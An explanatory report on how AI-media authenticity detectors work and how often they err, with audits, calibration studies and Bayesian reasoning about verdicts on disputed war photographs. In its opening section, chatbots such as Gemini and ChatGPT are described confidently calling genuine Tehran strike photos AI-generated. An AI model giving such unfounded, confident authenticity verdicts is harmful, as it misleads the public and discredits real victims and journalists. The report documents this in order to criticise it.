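# When fallible detectors judge disputed media: errors, consequences and alternatives

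## What do authenticity detectors measure, and what counts as an error?

On March 1, 2026, a strike hit Niloofar Square in eastern Tehran, and the photojournalist Erfan Kouchari took pictures of the victims that The Guardian and The Telegraph later published. An X user posted "heatmaps" of the pictures, together with answers from the chatbots Gemini and ChatGPT, as evidence that AI had very likely generated all of them. The pictures were genuine. *How AI Content Detection is Being Weaponized in the Iran War* (anlen and Alimardani, 2026) points out that a second photographer shot the same scene seconds later from another position.

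Disputes of this kind have become common because software now produces photographs, voices and video that many people cannot tell from real ones. In *DF26* (2026), a collection of recent deepfakes (AI-made or AI-altered videos, usually of people), student volunteers judged 76.0% of the real videos correctly but only 52.6% of the fake ones, close to the 50% expected from guessing. An authenticity detector, or authenticity classifier, is software meant to do better. It takes a media file and outputs a score or a verdict on whether AI made or altered it. Social networks use detectors to find synthetic posts, insurers use them to check the evidence in claims, and fact-checkers use them to help assess suspicious pictures from wars or elections.

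### Five ways of judging a file

A trained detector learns from many real and AI-made files, picking up statistical patterns, mostly invisible to the eye, that separate the two groups.

Some AI companies hide a pattern in whatever their tools produce (Google's is called SynthID), and a matching watermark reader checks files for that pattern. If the reader finds nothing, the file may still come from another company's tool. GIJN's *Spotting Deepfakes in an Election Year*, a guide by two staff members of the human rights group WITNESS based on tests from February 2024, makes the same point about the classifiers that companies publish for their own output. Watermark readers can also report a watermark in files that have none. In *Latent Watermarks under Generative Editing* (2026), seven watermarking schemes had false-positive rates from about 0.8% to 3.4%.

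Under C2PA, an open standard whose records the public knows as Content Credentials, a camera or editing program attaches a cryptographically signed statement of a file's origin and edits. This provenance record travels with the file, and checking it doesn't require analysing the pixels. But these records sometimes go missing. Hive, a company that sells detectors, reports any C2PA data alongside its own scores, and its *Image and Video Detection* documentation warns customers that such metadata "can be stripped or falsified".

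Human forensic examination is slower. Specialists study the file, usually with several tools, and explain what they found. Since March 2023, WITNESS has run the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, which connects fact-checkers and journalists with such specialists. *TRIED* (anlen and Wojciak, 2025) describes one of its cases, in which a vice-presidential candidate in Ghana dismissed a video of his own speech as a deepfake. The experts concluded that the video was authentic but struggled to document this, because it is harder to prove that nobody manipulated a file than to find a manipulation. Detection is getting harder for experts too. Hany Farid, a leading examiner of manipulated images, said in Iowa Public Radio's *He's trained in spotting deepfakes* (2026) that deepfakes now evade tools he built himself.

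Judgments by untrained viewers are no substitute for such an examination. *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026) describes the case of Saeed Ismail, a young man raising money for food in Gaza. Strangers online accused him of being an AI creation because the embroidered English on his blanket was garbled, though garbled English is common on cheap textiles.

Finally, a person can upload a picture to a general chatbot and ask whether it is real. The chatbot writes a reply as it would to any other question. Unless its maker has connected it to one of the methods above, that reply rests on no threshold tested for the purpose, though it may sound just as confident. Two chatbots supplied part of the case against Kouchari's photographs. The heatmaps, which imitated a forensic tool, appear to have been fabricated. Two specialists who examined them for anlen and Alimardani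 found them unlike real forensic output, and one thought AI had made them.

### From training examples to a verdict

Developers train a detector on files labelled real and files labelled fake, and the two sets must not differ in irrelevant ways. Keuper and Keuper (2025), in *Deepfakes*, recall that in earlier benchmarks the real images were compressed JPEG files of many shapes while the fakes were uncompressed squares, so a detector could do well by recognising the file format. *Reduce the Artifacts Bias for More Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) addresses this by running each real photograph through the part of an image generator that converts a picture into a compact code and rebuilds it, then labelling the rebuilt copy fake. The original and the copy show the same scene at the same size and in the same format, which leaves only the trace of the rebuilding for the detector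 to learn.

Such traces include weakened fine detail and unnatural patterns in the frequency spectrum, which describes how quickly brightness changes across the picture. They may be unrelated to what the picture shows. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) demonstrates this with inpainting, where AI fills in one region of a real photograph. Inpainting tools tend to rebuild the whole picture, so they leave traces outside the edited region too. When the researchers restored the original pixels outside that region, the performance of detectors, including commercial ones, fell towards chance. The AI-made object was still in the picture, so the detectors had been responding to the rebuilt background.

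From these traces the network computes a single number, the logit *f*, which can be any positive or negative value. A standard function then squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−f))

A logit of 0 gives a score of 50%, and a logit of 3.5 gives about 97%. Finally, the detector compares the score with a threshold and gives the verdict "AI-generated" if the score is higher and "real" otherwise. The usual threshold is 50%, but developers can choose another. *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift* (2026) tested 99 thresholds from 0.01 to 0.99 on held-back images and kept the one with the best average of the accuracies on real and AI-generated images. That procedure treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, and the paper notes that the right threshold depends on the consequences of each kind.

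Commercial products add their own steps. Hive says its deepfake model finds every face in the input, scores each one, and returns the highest score. The model therefore has many chances to find a suspicious face in a crowd scene, but has no face to score in a picture of a burning building with nobody in it.

### Why a score of 97% need not mean a 97% chance

In the spring of 2026, Hive's detector gave a genuine video of the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, a 96.9% probability of being AI-generated, according to *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users* (Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez, 2026), a report for NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. That figure is closer to a measure of how the video compares with the detector's training files than to the odds that somebody faked it, though it looks like the latter.

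Yang, Goenawan and colleagues (2026), in *Your AI-Generated Image Detector Can Secretly Achieve SOTA Accuracy, If Calibrated*, set out the reason mathematically. For a file *x*, a well-trained network's logit amounts to

f(x) = log [ P(x | fake) / P(x | real) ] + log [ P(fake) / P(real) ]

with every probability taken from the training data. The first term measures how much more typical the file is of the training fakes than of the training photographs. The second reflects the mix of the two piles, and it is zero if they are equally large. When the detector goes to work on the open internet, both terms can be wrong. The share of fakes among the files that people check (the base rate) is unlikely to match the training mix, and the fakes come from newer generators. Yang and colleagues show what the second change does to CNNSpot, a detector whose training fakes all came from one early generator,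 ProGAN. Fed with images from Midjourney, which it had never seen, it tended to score them as real.

One proposed repair is to estimate a single constant from a small sample of the new material and shift every logit by it. The derivation assumes that real photographs stay roughly the same, but Keuper and Keuper argue that they have changed. Over 90% of photographs now come from smartphones, which fuse several exposures and clean up the result with neural networks related to those in image generators. If Keuper and Keuper are right, a single constant meant to correct for changes in the fakes cannot fully repair the detector.

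People who read "97%" assume that the detector is calibrated, meaning that 97% of the files it scores at 0.97 are fake, and likewise for every other score. Neural networks are not automatically calibrated. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) showed that their confidence could become less reliable even while their accuracy improved.

To measure how well detector scores work as probabilities, *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* (Biswas, 2026) sorted scored frames into 15 equal groups from lowest to highest score, compared each group's average score with its share of fakes, and averaged the gaps. Across three face-forgery detectors and 61 combinations of detector and generator, the average gap ranged from 0.02, which is excellent, to 0.58, which makes the score worthless as a probability. The gap was widest for the generators that a detector was worst at recognising, so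 a high score tends to be least reliable there.

With around 100 labelled frames from the same generator, Biswas could correct the scores to within a few percentage points, even for a detector that was barely better than guessing. Without such examples, the correction failed where the detector was weak. When Biswas fitted a correction on familiar generators and applied it unchanged to others, the average gap was 0.033 where the detector was strong and 0.451 where it was weak. Calibration alone does not make a detector useful. If 83% of a collection is fake, a program that gives every file a score of 83% is perfectly calibrated but does not help its user identify which files are fake.

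Someone checking a contested photograph from Tehran usually can't collect labelled examples of the right kind, because nobody knows which generator made it, if any did. They can't simply lower every score either, because the detector may be underconfident. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports a system that was badly overconfident on a set of manipulated, degraded images but underconfident on another benchmark, where it gave scores of about 0.65 to items of which about 87% were fake.

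### Two kinds of error and one threshold

A false positive is a genuine item that the detector calls AI-made or altered. A false negative is an AI-made or altered item that it calls genuine. Raising the threshold for flagging an item reduces false positives but increases false negatives, and lowering it does the opposite.

von Stryk and Keuper (2026), in *LAION-Mobile*, supply figures that make the trade concrete. They ran eleven published detectors, and a modified version of one of them, on a 2026 benchmark of real and modern AI-made images. The table restates their results for one of the better performers, a 2023 detector called UnivFD, as counts per 1,000 genuine and 1,000 AI-made images. The first and last rows hold for any detector by definition.

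| Where the threshold sits | Genuine images wrongly flagged (of 1,000) | AI-made images missed (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| So high that nothing exceeds it | 0 | 1,000 |
| High | 10 | 971 |
| Somewhat lower | 50 | 897 |
| So low that everything exceeds it | 1,000 | 0 |

A stronger detector would have far better middle rows, but it would still have to operate somewhere between the two ends. The right point depends on how the detector is used. A platform that sends flagged posts to a human reviewer can tolerate many more false positives than a newsroom that is about to call a war photographer's work fake.

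The threshold also makes a single advertised error rate hard to interpret. Von Stryk and Keuper chose UnivFD's threshold in two defensible ways, setting it where the detector's two error rates were equal, first on images from an older family of generators and then on the 2026 benchmark. With the first threshold, the detector flagged 0.2% of about 9,000 smartphone photographs but caught essentially none of the modern generated images. With the second, it flagged 39.1% of the same photographs. Using the same threshold for different detectors does not make them comparable either. In the tests of *REALIS* (2026), all at a threshold of 0.5, some detectors flagged under 1% of real images and one flagged up to 59%.

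### What "fake" can mean

Both definitions of error take for granted that everyone agrees which items are fake, and they do not.

Pictures generated entirely by AI are the easy case. *Fact check* (Baig and Kietzmann, 2026) acknowledges that such images of Iran, which a photo agency supplied to newsrooms in 2026, misled Deutsche Welle and others. Real photographs that someone has altered to change their meaning are harder. WITNESS testers replaced a car with a tank in a photograph of Ukrainian refugees, and a detector from early 2024 rated the result as unlikely to be AI-generated. That rating was defensible as an answer to whether AI generated the picture, since most of it was a photograph, but it was useless to a reader who wanted to know whether there had been a tank.

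Cosmetic enhancement causes the opposite problem. Blachez and colleagues used AI tools to improve the lighting and blur the background in 15 authentic news images, then submitted them to five detectors. Two detectors each flagged 27% of the images as AI-generated, and another, ScamAI, flagged 93%. The results differed partly because the companies had different standards for what to flag. A co-founder of ScamAI said its tool would classify a real image with an AI filter as manipulated, whereas the founder of Sightengine said its base model was made to flag fully generated or heavily edited images. Under ScamAI's standard, it would be correct to flag Kouchari's heavily processed version of his Tehran photographs if his editing software used AI. Under the definition in *LAION-Mobile*, where an image is fake only if a generative model synthesised its content, the same flag would be a false positive.

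Keuper and Keuper want to ask whether someone altered an image with harmful intent, rather than whether it was altered at all. They concede that nobody can determine intent from the pixels. An image altered without harmful intent can also mislead people. After federal immigration agents shot Alex Pretti in Minneapolis in January 2026, an AI-enhanced version of a grainy video frame went viral. Pretti was holding a phone, and some viewers of the sharpened image mistook it for a weapon, according to The Express Tribune (2026).

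Impersonation can be done with or without AI. Audio detectors are built to catch cloned voices and face-swap detectors to catch swapped faces, and a tool built for something else may rate both as real. WITNESS testers gave a detector for AI-generated images a still from a face-swapped video of Vladimir Putin, and it rated the still likely to be real. A phone call from a human mimic contains no traces of AI, and neither does unaltered footage of a staged scene.

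Miscaptioned material is the clearest example of an authentic file that misleads. In March 2026, X users passed off footage of a 2015 chemical warehouse explosion in Tianjin, China, as footage of the war in Iran, and PolitiFact (2026) traced it to its origin. A perfect detector would call that footage genuine, and a viewer who took "genuine" to mean "true" would become more convinced of the false claim. Some researchers now separate authenticity from truth in their test sets. For *WildAIGC-Bench* (2026), reviewers checked each image against evidence about that particular image, so that a real photograph with a false claim kept the label "real".

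Even an undisputed recording establishes only some of the facts. CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect* (2026) recounts that after a missile destroyed an Iranian elementary school in February 2026, Iran released video as evidence that the missile was American, while President Trump suggested that it might have been somebody else's. Authenticating that video would establish that a camera had recorded a missile. People who can match landmarks and identify weapons would still need to determine where and when the video was filmed and who had fired the missile.

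## How often are detectors wrong about the media people dispute?

During the Iran war, popular detectors were often wrong even about whether AI had made or altered a file, which is the question developers built them to answer.

### Five detectors and 15 war photographs

In late April and early May 2026, Blachez and colleagues took 15 genuine images of the war from Google Earth and from outlets such as Reuters, the Associated Press and The Guardian. They had ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok each make a light and a heavy edit of five of the images. The light edits improved the lighting and blurred the background. The heavy edits changed what the picture showed, for instance by adding a missile hitting a ship, smoke over a nuclear facility or Iranian markings on a plane. The team cropped Gemini's versions to remove the watermark. They ran all 45 images through five detectors and counted a score of 50%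 or more as "AI-generated". The table shows how many images each detector flagged.

| Detector | Genuine (of 15) | Lightly edited (of 15) | Heavily altered (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScamAI | 6 | 14 | 12 |
| ZeroGPT | 3 | 12 | 14 |
| AI or Not | 1 | 13 | 15 |
| Hive | 0 | 4 | 9 or 11 |
| Sightengine | 0 | 4 | 5 |

Hive's last figure is uncertain because the audit gives it both as nine of 15 and as 73.33%, which would be 11.

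Across the five tools, 10 of the 75 verdicts on genuine images (13.3%) were false positives. The rate for individual tools ranged from zero to 40%. Hive and Sightengine never flagged a genuine image, but they also missed the most heavily altered ones, as one would expect of detectors with a high threshold for flagging.

AI or Not seems to avoid that trade-off, with one false positive and no misses, but only if its 13 flags on the lightly edited pictures count as correct. If a lightly edited picture, such as a brightened news photograph, still counts as genuine, then AI or Not wrongly flagged 14 of 30 pictures and ScamAI 20, compared with four each for Hive and Sightengine.

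The tools gave conflicting verdicts on 35 of the 45 images. When the testers used AI to add "No Kings", a slogan of protests against President Trump, to a photographed Iranian missile, three tools labeled the picture AI-generated and two labeled it real. A person who checks an image with several detectors will therefore usually get conflicting results.

A detector that wrongly flags one genuine photograph in ten would have about a 21% chance of making no mistakes on a sample of only 15, so the zero errors for Hive and Sightengine are weak evidence that their false positives are rare. Hive's detector also flagged the genuine Netanyahu video. ScamAI's six errors are compatible with a long-run error rate between about 16% and 68%. The testers chose the photographs themselves, so 13.3% is not an estimate for war pictures in general.

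They also used the free or cheapest version of each tool, and better ones may exist. AI or Not's chief executive, Anatoly Kvitnitsky, told Michigan Public (2024) that the general model open to the public was less accurate than those his company trained for particular clients. Still, people arguing on X are likely to use the cheap versions.

Four of the five companies replied to NewsGuard, while Hive did not answer two emails. ScamAI's co-founder, Dennis Ng, said that detectors generally need high resolution to recognise a real image, and that his company could adjust its model for specific uses. Rawad Baroud, the chief executive of ZeroGPT, cited resizing, compression, unusual lighting, high contrast and blur, and said that news images from conflict zones "can often contain several of these qualities". Kvitnitsky said low image quality sometimes affects the result. Sightengine's founder said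 the company has more advanced models for lighter edits. These explanations are plausible, and other tests support some of them, but they also mean that the tools are weakest on the kind of picture that people dispute in a war.

### Advertised accuracy and field tests

AI or Not advertises 98.9% accuracy, which the company measured itself on a public academic dataset. ScamAI says its model generally reaches 95.3%. Sightengine claims the highest accuracy in the field and cites a university study, and Hive cites a 2024 study in which its model beat competing models and human experts. ZeroGPT publishes no accuracy figure for images. Excluding the audit's lightly edited pictures, AI or Not got 29 of the remaining 30 images right, close to its claim, while ScamAI got 21 right, or 70%.

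An accuracy figure is hard to interpret because it depends on the mix of files in the test:

accuracy = (share of fakes × fraction of fakes caught) + (share of genuine items × fraction of genuine items passed)

A program can score well by calling everything fake if nearly everything in the test is fake. In September 2025, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested commercial tools for *Fit for Purpose?* on 232 images and 173 videos from a database of political media that had circulated on social networks, mostly in the United States. Ten hired annotators had judged each file by eye, and specialists in political deepfakes had rechecked the doubtful ones. More than four in five of the files were fake. One free AI model that answered "fake" every time scored 86% on the images and 82% on the videos. Only four of the nine commercial image tools beat it, and none of the three video tools did. Several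 of the companies advertised accuracy above 98% or 99%, but four of the image tools scored below 65%.

The AUC, or area under the curve, is a fairer measure than accuracy. It is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine item, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. It doesn't depend on the mix of real and fake items or on the threshold for calling an item fake. Incode, a tool mainly for identity checks that rejects pictures without a clear face, had 91% accuracy on the images but an AUC of 0.53. Hive had 84% accuracy but an AUC of 0.94, so its scores separated real from fake quite well, but its threshold was poorly set for this material.

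Hive did worse on video, with 44.5% accuracy. It must have missed most of the fakes. Lin and colleagues comment that the tool tends to call real videos fake, but that can't explain the low accuracy, because so few of the videos were real that misjudging all of them would leave accuracy above 80%.

Other researchers have built larger collections. For *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) gathered files that people had flagged as suspicious in 2024, either on social media or through TrueMedia.org, a non-profit checking service that journalists used. They tested the December 2024 versions of 22 commercial models on these files, under contracts that required them to report the scores without company names. In *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, BitMind tested the April 2026 version of the detector it sells on the same collection. *WildAIGC-Bench* uses news events and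 fact-checks to find AI-made and AI-edited images already in circulation, and matches them with genuine photographs of similar subjects. For *CivicBench*, Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026) generated clips of invented politicians and combined them with real footage of speeches, briefings, legislatures and protests. The fake clips never circulated, but the real ones are the kind of footage that people dispute.

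For audio, *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026), a technical paper from an audio-detector company, summarises a test on fakes from social media. It reports an equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where the false positive and false negative rates are equal. Guessing would give an equal error rate of 50%.

| Medium | Test | Files | Detectors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Chandra and colleagues | 1,975 images from 2024 | Best commercial model, December 2024 | Accuracy 82%, AUC 0.90 |
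| Images | *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* | Same collection | BitMind, April 2026 | AUC 0.915 |
| Images | Lin and colleagues | 232 political images | Nine commercial tools, September 2025 | Accuracy 49% to 94% |
| Images | *WildAIGC-Bench* | 600 fakes, 638 genuine photographs | Ten research detectors, 2026 | 16% to 38% of fakes caught, 2% to 26% of genuine photographs flagged |
| Video | Chandra and colleagues | 45 hours from 2024 | Best commercial model, December 2024 | Accuracy 78%, AUC 0.79 |
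| Video | *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* | Same collection | BitMind, April 2026 | AUC 0.822 |
| Video | Lin and colleagues | 173 political videos | Three commercial tools, September 2025 | Accuracy 45% to 77% |
| Video | Cakiroglu and colleagues | 10,800 generated clips, 2,632 real ones | Published research detectors, 2026 | AUC 0.45 to 0.78, 11% to 15% of real clips flagged |
| Audio | Chandra and colleagues | 56.5 hours from 2024 | Best commercial model, December 2024 | Accuracy 89%, AUC 0.93 |
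| Audio | *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* | Social-media fakes in 14 languages | Eleven academic detectors | Equal error rate 40% to 50% |

The commercial tools generally did better than the free research detectors, but they did worse on video than on images. BitMind's detector had an AUC of 0.82 on video, but at a threshold strict enough for public accusations, with false positives held to 1%, it missed 76% of the fake videos. BitMind deserves some credit for publishing that figure about its own product. The detector's gains over the 2024 tools are small, given that BitMind had sixteen more months and the fakes had not changed.

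Laboratory results are a poor guide to these errors. AASIST, an audio detector, had a perfect AUC of 1.00 on its original test data but 0.43 on the files from 2024, worse than guessing. One image detector in *WildAIGC-Bench* averaged 95% accuracy across eight other benchmarks (weighting real and fake images equally) but only 61% on this one. Some of the older benchmarks were too easy. *Déjà VAE* (2026) reports that a widely used one overstates how well detectors do in the wild, and its researchers warned the makers of Chameleon, a popular test set, that detectors could use the metadata as a shortcut.

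Detector thresholds don't carry over from one kind of material to another. Cakiroglu and colleagues tested detectors with thresholds meant to produce 5% false positives and found two to three times that rate on real political footage. A fact-checker who relied on the 5% figure would badly underestimate how often the detectors flag genuine speeches and protests as fake.

The field tests also have weaknesses. Lin and colleagues had few genuine items, so they measured false positives poorly. *WildAIGC-Bench* left out the vendors' own products and could include only fakes that someone had documented. Chandra and colleagues used commercial detectors to help label the hardest audio, which probably inflates the commercial audio scores. They also removed images and videos without realistic faces, so their figures don't show how well the tools handle other scenes, such as a burning building. Their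 labels otherwise seem reliable. When the team's leader rechecked a tenth of the files, the two labellers disagreed on fewer than 10%. The researchers therefore think 90% accuracy is achievable, though no commercial model reached it.

### Why disputed files are harder

People send a file to a detector because they can't tell by looking whether it is real. Chandra and colleagues note that the media users uploaded to their collection was often hard for humans to classify. Disputed media is therefore a selection of difficult cases, both real and fake. In *Testing AI or Not* (2023), the investigative journalism group Bellingcat gave that detector 20 photographs by entrants in photography competitions, and it called six of them AI-generated. Those six were mostly sharp, colourful and oddly lit, as a striking news picture may be.

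The hardest cases tend to reach the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force. *Introducing the MNW Benchmark for AI Forensics* (Roca, Postiglione and colleagues, 2025) describes how the force sorts its results for use in testing detectors. The force labels each file "likely-manipulated", "likely-authentic" or "inconsistent". The last label means that the experts could not reach a conclusion, for reasons that include poor quality, heavy compression, and gaps in language or context. Even specialists, who have better tools than the public, sometimes give no verdict, an option that a single percentage score does not offer.

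#### Compression and re-recording

Social networks and messaging apps shrink and recompress what people upload. Compression discards fine detail, including many of the traces of AI generation. In a test by Bellingcat, the detector AI or Not recognised all 100 images from the generator Midjourney as AI-generated at their original size. When the testers compressed ten of them from between 1.2 and 2.2 megabytes to between 300 and 500 kilobytes, the tool labelled seven as real. All seven were photorealistic, and the three it still recognised were drawings and paintings.

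That was an early tool, but the effect persists. BitMind's 2026 detector had an AUC of 0.936 on the original images in a large benchmark of face swaps, 0.855 after JPEG compression and 0.799 after the images were reduced in size. Lin and colleagues found much less change when they compressed, blurred and rotated their political files, probably because social networks had already caused most of the loss in quality.

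According to anlen and Wojciak, some of the response force's experts declined cases where the quality was too low. A clip that supposedly showed the president of the Philippines taking cocaine was too poor for detectors to be useful.

Re-recording is worse, because it adds a second camera or microphone. In June 2025 the force received a clip of Israeli strikes on Borhan Street in Tehran that somebody had made by filming CCTV footage as it played on a monitor. Wojciak and anlen (2025) explain in *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection* that each such step strips metadata and obscures the traces that detectors rely on. The same thing happens with sound. An alleged WhatsApp conversation with the former Bolivian president Evo Morales reached the force as a recording of the audio playing on another device. *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* cites a test called EchoFake, in which researchers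 played real and fake speech through loudspeakers and recorded it again. Detectors not specially trained for this had equal error rates between 38% and 56%.

#### Explosions, radios and missing languages

The Borhan Street clip was also difficult for detectors because it showed an explosion. Many detectors look for manipulated faces and are ineffective on fires, night-time operations and bombed buildings. Wojciak and anlen report the same difficulty with a video of the bombing of Evin prison in Tehran. Chandra and colleagues found that video detectors' accuracy was 17% lower on videos where the manipulation affected something other than a face, such as an object or a location, and 31% lower where some faces were fake and others real.

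A similar mismatch caused detectors to fail on a leaked walkie-talkie transmission from Sudan that seemed to record military leaders ordering attacks on civilians. The detectors' training data did not include walkie-talkie audio, according to *Five Real-World Failures Expose Need for Effective Detection of AI-Generated Media* (anlen, 2025), and the analysts reported low confidence rather than guess. Developers can hardly collect every format in advance. Kvitnitsky told Michigan Public that a phone call, a YouTube video, a Spotify song and a TikTok clip each leave a different kind of trace.

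In Cambodia, a leaked recording purportedly captured a former prime minister ordering an assassination. Some tools could not analyse it because they did not support Khmer, and background noise and heavy compression interfered with others. The force also found that tools lacked training data for Bolivian Spanish and Libyan Arabic. Experts who don't speak the language can't catch a tool's mistakes by listening, so they have to rely on its output alone. These problems mostly affect people outside wealthy, English-speaking countries.

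In audio, though, music may be a larger obstacle than language. Chandra and colleagues analysed errors in detectors they had retrained on part of their collection. Non-English speech lowered accuracy by about 7% and background noise by about 8%, but music lowered it by 18%. Music also raised the share of fakes that the detectors missed by 26%, and people who make deepfakes commonly add it. The response force struggled with a recording that supposedly featured the president of Georgia because loud music covered the relevant traces. Overlapping voices also caused difficulty in an alleged call between an Indian politician and a YouTube influencer.

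Skin colour can also matter. When the force examined a suspected deepfake of a political figure in Ghana, the tools returned uncertain results, which anlen attributes partly to compression and partly to the man's darker skin. We can't tell from one case how large the effect is. Chandra and colleagues found no significant link between skin colour and detector errors on their images, but they caution that the detectors performed so badly overall that a difference would have been hard to see.

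#### Small edits and harmless ones

A forger may be able to change a photograph's meaning by editing only a small part of it. Roca and colleagues note that such edits, known as inpainting, are generally harder to detect than fully generated pictures. Two of the force's cases in 2025 involved inpainting. One concerned Nigerian officials at the Tokyo International Conference on African Development, and the other showed Ukrainian children holding signs associated with the Azov military unit.

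*WildAIGC-Bench* tested 24 detectors on 20 edited images and their originals. A detector succeeded on a pair if it accepted the original and rejected the edit. Most of the detectors accepted both images in 17 of the 20 pairs. In one pair, somebody had removed two parked vehicles from a photograph of a shopfront and submitted the edited version as evidence that a fire hazard was gone. None of the detectors told the two versions apart.

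Harmless edits cause the opposite error, a false alarm. In Georgia, a detector flagged a video used as evidence in a legal proceeding against protesters because it had blurred areas and a red circle around an important detail. The force's experts recognised these as ordinary editing. Text overlays, which are very common on social media images, can also mislead detectors. In Chandra and colleagues' collection, accuracy was 9% lower on images that had them.

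### Where detectors do well

Detectors appear to be more reliable on clear recordings of one person speaking. Anlen and Wojciak describe a deepfake of a former adviser to Ukraine's president speaking straight to the camera, with clear audio and no background noise. Tools are highly accurate on material like this. The force's experts also got more reliable results from a recording that purportedly featured Vladimir Putin, because it had only one speaker and little noise.

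Easy fakes are a large part of what circulates. The New York Times' *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?* (2026) reports more than 1,000 scans with over a dozen detectors and chatbots. The results were more mixed than the companies had promised, but many of the tools could detect basic fakes. In Lin and colleagues' study, four of the nine commercial image tools had AUCs above 0.94 on political images that had already been through social networks. A good commercial tool can therefore be informative about an ordinary disputed image, even if its threshold is wrong.

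Regular retraining improves detection. BitMind compared successive versions of its detector on media from generators that were not in the oldest version's training data. The AUC rose from 0.842 to 0.902 for images and from 0.864 to 0.936 for video. BitMind has an interest in this result because it sells a detector that it keeps updating, but the result is consistent with the poor scores of the research detectors, which nobody had retrained.

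Audio detectors can be far better than human listeners on clean recordings. *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026) reports an equal error rate of 0.14% for the company's own detector on a standard laboratory set of 680,774 recordings. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026), 1,768 participants made 35,532 judgments about real and synthetic speech. They recognised 71% of the fakes but only 64% of the genuine recordings, down from 73% in a similar study in 2021. A detector was right 94.5% of the time on the same task. Its accuracy fell to about 84% on two families of voice generator, one of which now dominates open-source voice synthesis and builds speech piece by piece, much as a chatbot builds text.

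## How much should one detector verdict change anyone's mind?

Error rates describe how a detector treats files whose status the testers already know. Someone looking at a disputed photograph knows the verdict and wants to know whether the photograph is fake. Bayes' rule gives the probability that it is fake, using the detector's error rates and an estimate of how likely the photograph was to be fake before anyone ran the tool.

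### The arithmetic of a verdict

In the audit by Blachez and colleagues, the detector ScamAI flagged 12 of the 15 heavily altered images (80%) and 6 of the 15 genuine ones (40%). At those rates, if it checked 100 war photographs, of which 10 were fake and 90 genuine, it would flag 8 of the fakes and 36 of the genuine photographs. Of the 44 flagged photographs, 8 would be fake, so a flag would raise the chance that a photograph is fake from 10% to about 18%.

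The pattern is easier to see in odds. Before the test, the odds of fakery were 10 to 90. Afterwards, among the flagged photographs, they are 8 to 36. The odds have doubled, because ScamAI flags fakes twice as often as genuine pictures. In general:

odds of fakery after the verdict = odds before × (how often fakes get this verdict ÷ how often genuine items get it)

The part in brackets is called the likelihood ratio. AI or Not flagged all 15 altered images and one genuine one, so its ratio is 15. A flag from it turns odds of 1 to 9 into 15 to 9, raising a 10% suspicion that a photograph is altered to 62.5%. That is a large change, but the photograph still has more than a one-in-three chance of being genuine.

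If AI or Not wrongly flags one genuine photograph in 15, that does not mean a flagged photograph has a 14 in 15 chance of being fake. Assuming that it does is a mistake known in court as the prosecutor's fallacy, which confuses the chance of the evidence if the defendant is innocent with the chance that the defendant is innocent given the evidence.

The rule also applies to "real" verdicts. Sightengine rated all 15 genuine photographs as real, but also 10 of the 15 heavily altered ones. The ratio for its "real" verdict is therefore 0.67, which lowers a 10% suspicion only to about 7%.

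A test that gives the same result for genuine and fake pictures has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change anyone's mind. anlen and Alimardani describe an X account that presented a "normal map" of a New York Times photograph from Tehran as evidence of fabrication. Normal maps come from 3D graphics, and applying one to a flat photograph converts its pixel gradients into coloured patterns whether or not the photograph is genuine.

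### Fake compared with what?

These ratios compare heavily altered images with untouched photographs. In many disputes, the likelier innocent explanation is that somebody brightened a real picture with an AI tool. AI or Not flagged 13 of the 15 lightly edited images, so its ratio for that comparison is 15 to 13, or about 1.15, and a flag raises a 10% suspicion to 11%. ScamAI flagged more of the lightly edited images than of the heavily altered ones (14 against 12), so its flag would be slight evidence for the innocent explanation.

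This matters for the café video of Benjamin Netanyahu that Hive rated 96.9% likely to be AI-generated. Blachez and colleagues think a filter or light edit that slightly blurred the background caused the result. Hive flagged four of their 15 lightly edited images and either nine or 11 of the heavily altered ones. If those rates carry over to video, Hive's verdict should have raised a viewer's odds that the video was faked, rather than filtered, by a factor of less than three.

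### What 15 photographs can establish

Hive and Sightengine flagged none of the 15 genuine photographs in the audit. Calculating their likelihood ratios from this result would mean dividing by a false-positive rate of zero. A flag from either tool still doesn't make fakery certain, because the true rate may be higher. If a tool wrongly flags a share *p* of genuine photographs, the chance that it flags none of 15 is (1 − *p*)^15. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 18%, so a true error rate of up to about 18% is still reasonably compatible with the audit result.

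At an error rate of 18%, Hive's ratio would be about 3.3 (counting nine altered images as caught) and Sightengine's about 1.8. A flag from Sightengine could therefore be even weaker evidence than one from ScamAI. By the same standard, AI or Not's single error is compatible with a true error rate of up to 28%. At that rate, its ratio would be 3.6, and a flag would raise a 10% suspicion to about 28% instead of 62.5%.

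Ali (2026), in *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection*, tested Hive on more pictures, 200 genuine photographs from Flickr and 200 fakes made with OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 that people had posted on X. Hive flagged 168 of the fakes and none of the genuine photographs. By Ali's slightly stricter standard, zero errors in 200 are compatible with a true error rate of up to 1.83%. Even at that rate, Hive would be about 46 times as likely to flag a fake as a genuine photograph.

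However, people uploaded the Flickr photographs between 2004 and early 2014, so they predate most of the AI processing in today's smartphones, and nobody was disputing them. Because the likelihood ratio depends on the material as well as the tool, a Hive flag may be strong evidence about an old holiday snapshot but weak evidence about a compressed war photograph from 2026.

### Thousands of items at once

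Low starting odds cause the most trouble when somebody scans a large collection. Suppose 5% of 10,000 items are fake, and a detector catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of genuine items. It will flag 450 of the 500 fakes and 475 of the 9,500 genuine items. More than half of the flags are false, even though the detector's likelihood ratio is 18.

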